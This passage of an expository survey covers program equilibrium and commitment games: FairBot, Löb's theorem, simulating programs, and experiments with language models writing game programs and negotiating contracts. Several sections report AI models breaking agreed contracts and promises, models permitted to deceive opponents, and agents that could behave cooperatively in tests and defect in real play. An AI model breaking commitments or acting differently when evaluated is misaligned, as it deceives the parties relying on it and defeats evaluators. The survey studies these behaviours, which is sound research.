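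Now suppose firm 2's contract offer reveals its cost. After a breakdown, the low-cost firm 1 earns 256 if firm 2's cost is 80, since firm 2 then produces nothing, but only about 128 if the cost is 52, for an average of 192. Learning the cost makes refusal less profitable for firm 1, although information usually helps the person who receives it, because a low-cost firm 2 knows that firm 1 will produce less and expands its own output from 8 to about 9.3. Firm 1 will therefore accept deals that it would otherwise turn down.

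A central designer who can't enforce punishments and must offer one contract that every type accepts has no such signals, so reciprocal contracts can support more outcomes than this designer can.

### Disclosure that a player can verify

The incentive condition is needed because players can lie about their types. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), Forges studies players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types, and finds that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that meet both the incentive and the participation condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on this result in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) by letting each player prove their type to chosen others, depending on what those others have committed to.

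Their example is a territorial dispute. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 fights. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is country 2's weak point. If a surprise attack gives country 1 a payoff of 1 at the right site and -2 at the wrong one, an attack without inspection loses 0.5 on average, so country 1 doesn't try it. After an inspection, it would attack the right site and gain 1. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens.

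Country 2 can solve this with conditional disclosure, admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a fair split and to not attacking. Since the inspectors check the facts, country 2 can't lie, and the incentive condition no longer applies. Only the participation condition remains, so the players can always reach an efficient agreement.

Efficient agreements may still be very unequal. In the double auction, the sellers held back goods only to stop high-value buyers from claiming low values. If buyers could prove their values, the agreement could sell both units every time, at 11/3 when both values are high and at 1 otherwise. This would be efficient, but each seller's expected payoff would be 2 and each buyer's would be zero.

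DiGiovanni and Clifton also turn their contracts into programs, building on Oesterheld's robust program equilibrium. With a small probability ε, each program discloses its owner's type and does its part of the deal unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the other programs to check whether they would do the same. The unconditional cases stop the programs from simulating one another forever. Because the programs test each other's behaviour instead of comparing exact text, two differently written programs can cooperate.

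The drawback is that cheating sometimes goes unpunished. The most a player can gain by switching programs is (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 1 percent.

These programs need a shared source of random numbers, but not a mediator to choose actions. They also have to keep private information out of the code that other players read. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. In 2023 they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability the scheme requires.

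## AI agents that read code or sign contracts

Reciprocal contracts and Tennenholtz's program cooperate only with an exact match. This is a weakness because two companies that build AI agents separately would rarely write the same text, even if both want to cooperate. To fix this, researchers have proposed programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and programs that run the other program to check what it does.

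### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which reads the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

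Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 percent guessed that the programs would defect.

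The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot can find it and then cooperates, which makes P true. This reasoning uses only the programs' code, so the proof system can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate, so each player gets 3.

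A real program can't search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots still cooperate when they check only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, both searches fail and both programs defect.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, which an exact-match program can't do. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

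If a program searches for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that programs could try promising proofs first, and would finish almost at once if the right one came at the top of the list. Cooper and colleagues raise the more serious problem that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. FairBot defects against any program it can't analyse, including one that would have cooperated.

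Small changes in design can also reverse the result. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. With a high enough limit, two copies of this program defect against each other, because Löb's theorem also applies when P is "both programs defect". This happens even though the program looks more generous than FairBot.

### Cooperating after a simulation

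Oesterheld's program, which needs no proofs, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Suppose Row and Column both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Row's program may simulate Column's, which may simulate Row's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a one in ten chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, so the chain takes ten runs on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated. Both players' programs therefore cooperate, and each player gets 3.

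Now suppose Column switches to a program that always defects. Row's program cooperates a tenth of the time and otherwise copies the defection, so Column expects 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Column could also try a program that cooperates with some probability q. Row's program would then cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and Column would expect

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

This rises with q as long as ε is below 2/3, so Column can't do better than cooperate every time. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit for these payoffs.

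However, against a program that always defects, Row gets 0 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 instead of the 1 that Row could get by defecting. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the average to 0.99, but then two copies of the program need 100 runs on average to finish.

With three players, the method can fail. In the road game, Ann's program would have to simulate Ben's and Cara's, and each of those would have to simulate two more programs. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more runs on average, so the simulations multiply and may never end.

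Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and that count sets how many levels of simulation it runs. It passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they run fewer levels and the process stops. With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minmax payoff. Without them, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

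Oesterheld also shows that the two repairs, FairBot and the simulating program, cooperate with each other, although their texts have nothing in common. The simulating program copies FairBot's move, so a proof system can easily show that it will cooperate if FairBot does. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the simulating program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. Neither program cooperates with Tennenholtz's.

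### Language models that write programs

People wrote all of these programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can write such programs too.

The researchers first tested whether models understand such code. They gave 12 models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 percent correct. It still got 84.2 percent right after they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes on programs that randomize.

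In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other, and each program received the other's source code as input. In one game, the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. After each match, the models received each other's programs and wrote new ones. The researchers ran ten such series of ten matches.

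Some models had instructions only to maximize their own score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group had permission to deceive. The deceptive models did not score much better than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat.

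This experiment comes closest to Peters's game, because each player submits a rule whose action can depend on the other player's rule. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reading code. Over ten rounds and ten matches, players can also sustain cooperation as they would in any repeated game, by punishing a defection after seeing it. Tit for tat, for example, depends only on the opponent's past moves. A version with a single round and no rewriting would test Peters's idea better.

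Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of model became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximized their score took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these results approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose, since the simulation compares three sets of instructions, while a program equilibrium requires that no other program would earn more.

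### Language models that sign contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximize its own points. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game much like the road game, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The researchers tried every combination of models three times. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which better-scoring models spread through the population.

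| | Average score | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners, with each partner's record** | 0.32 | not measured |
| **Changing partners, with a fuller record** | 0.23 | not measured |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average. A contract in CoopEval is a set of payments between players that depend on their actions, which is different from a contract in Peters's sense. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, the players could agree that anyone who defects alone pays the other 2. A lone defector would then get 2 instead of 4, and a lone cooperator would get 2 instead of 0, so each player would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

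CoopEval's contracts change the players' payoffs but leave them free to choose their actions. They therefore don't test Peters's game, in which a reciprocal contract fixes its signer's action according to what the others have signed and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

The mediator is closer to Peters's reciprocal contracts. A player can delegate its decision to the mediator, which follows a public plan that depends on who else delegates. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then has the same payoffs as signing θ*. However, the models first proposed plans and voted for one, so all the players faced the same plan, which removes the problem of two players writing the same deal in different words.

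GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when a good plan had won the vote. Tewolde and colleagues say this is why contracts did better than the mediator at first, but not once the weaker models had mostly disappeared.

In *CoopEval*, one round of play settles each contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies deals that take longer to carry out. Two players cross a board of 16 squares and pay for each square with a chip of its colour. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to pay for the other's later moves and then not do it. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they broke 32 percent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

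The researchers then let the models negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- A coded contract lists squares and who pays for them. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay scores 0.
- A contract in ordinary language consists of the negotiation itself. Another language model reads it before each move and decides whether it applies.
- A points contract transfers part of a player's score to the other player if the first one reaches the goal.

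Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded contract and 46 percent with a contract in ordinary language. The models agreed to cover about as many squares under either kind of contract, but the contracts alone were often not enough to finish. With a contract in ordinary language, the models proposed fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often on the grounds that the contract already covered them.

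On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's score. Most of the results come from one game for each combination of model, board and contract type, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

Here, too, the players sign one shared agreement, whose terms depend on moves and results, not on other contracts. But Wyse and colleagues show how much enforcement matters, while Peters assumes that contracts are enforced.

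Sajja and colleagues (2026) removed enforcement altogether in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. AI models negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then decided each week whether to keep to it. Against partners who kept to the contract, the models broke it in 16 to 90 percent of games. Telling the models not to break it, or adding institutional incentives to comply, reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models also earned considerably less.

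### When agents see only part of each other

Programs that read each other's code know exactly what they face, but real AI agents may know only how another agent behaved in a few tests, or which company made it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this uncertainty by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code.

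Suppose Row can see only that Column's agent comes from a certain company. Column can then replace a cooperative agent with one from the same company that defects. Row sees no difference and still cooperates, so Column gets 4 instead of 3. Testing doesn't solve this if an agent can tell a test from the real game, because it can cooperate in the test and then defect in the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that, for any action, each player can find a program that takes it and looks the same to the opponent as their original program. Then, if players don't randomize over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves mutual defection. A player may therefore learn a great deal about an opponent's program and gain nothing, if what they see doesn't reveal how the program will act.

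They also simulated eight programs, including one that works like FairBot. The payoffs are the usual 3, 1, 4 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't affect the players' incentives. Each program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. The researchers varied this threshold and the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the available information removed.

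Cooperation appeared suddenly as programs got more information about their opponents. When programs had to be 80 percent sure and the information concerned the opponent's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty. At 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50 percent sure, cooperation required removing 14 percent of the uncertainty, or 7 percent if the information concerned the text of the code. Programs that had to be certain needed to identify the opponent exactly.

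These figures depend on the eight programs and on what the researchers assumed about an unsolved question concerning the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation when information was good, but there was no single threshold. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much real agents would need to know about each other.

### Incompatible demands

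Even perfect information doesn't determine which deal the players should make. In the earlier café example, two friends each get 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for missing each other. Suppose each submits a program that goes to its owner's favourite café if the other program will go there too, and stays at home otherwise. Each program reads the other correctly, finds that it will only go to a different café, and stays at home.

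Each friend would have gained by giving way, so this is not an equilibrium. But they submit their programs at the same time, and each may expect the other to give way, which makes it reasonable to commit to a tough demand. In a dispute between armed countries, the same mistake could lead to war. Proofs and simulations don't help, because each program already reads the other correctly and their demands still conflict over who should get more.

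Work on bargaining between AI systems offers a partial answer. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé let programs renegotiate. Each program keeps its original demand but adds a fallback in case the demands clash. If the other program also has a suitable fallback, both switch to an outcome that each player prefers to the clash. For example, the friends' programs might toss a shared coin to choose the café. If the other program has no fallback, the original demands stand.

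A player might still worry that a milder clash will encourage the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni and his coauthors show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player still prefers to include a fallback. They also show that players can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. For the friends, that payoff is 1 each instead of 0.

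Renegotiation can't guarantee more than this, and in some games the guarantee is useless. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome where Row cooperates and Column defects is efficient, because any change would make Column worse off. But Row gets 0 there, less than the 1 it gets when both defect.
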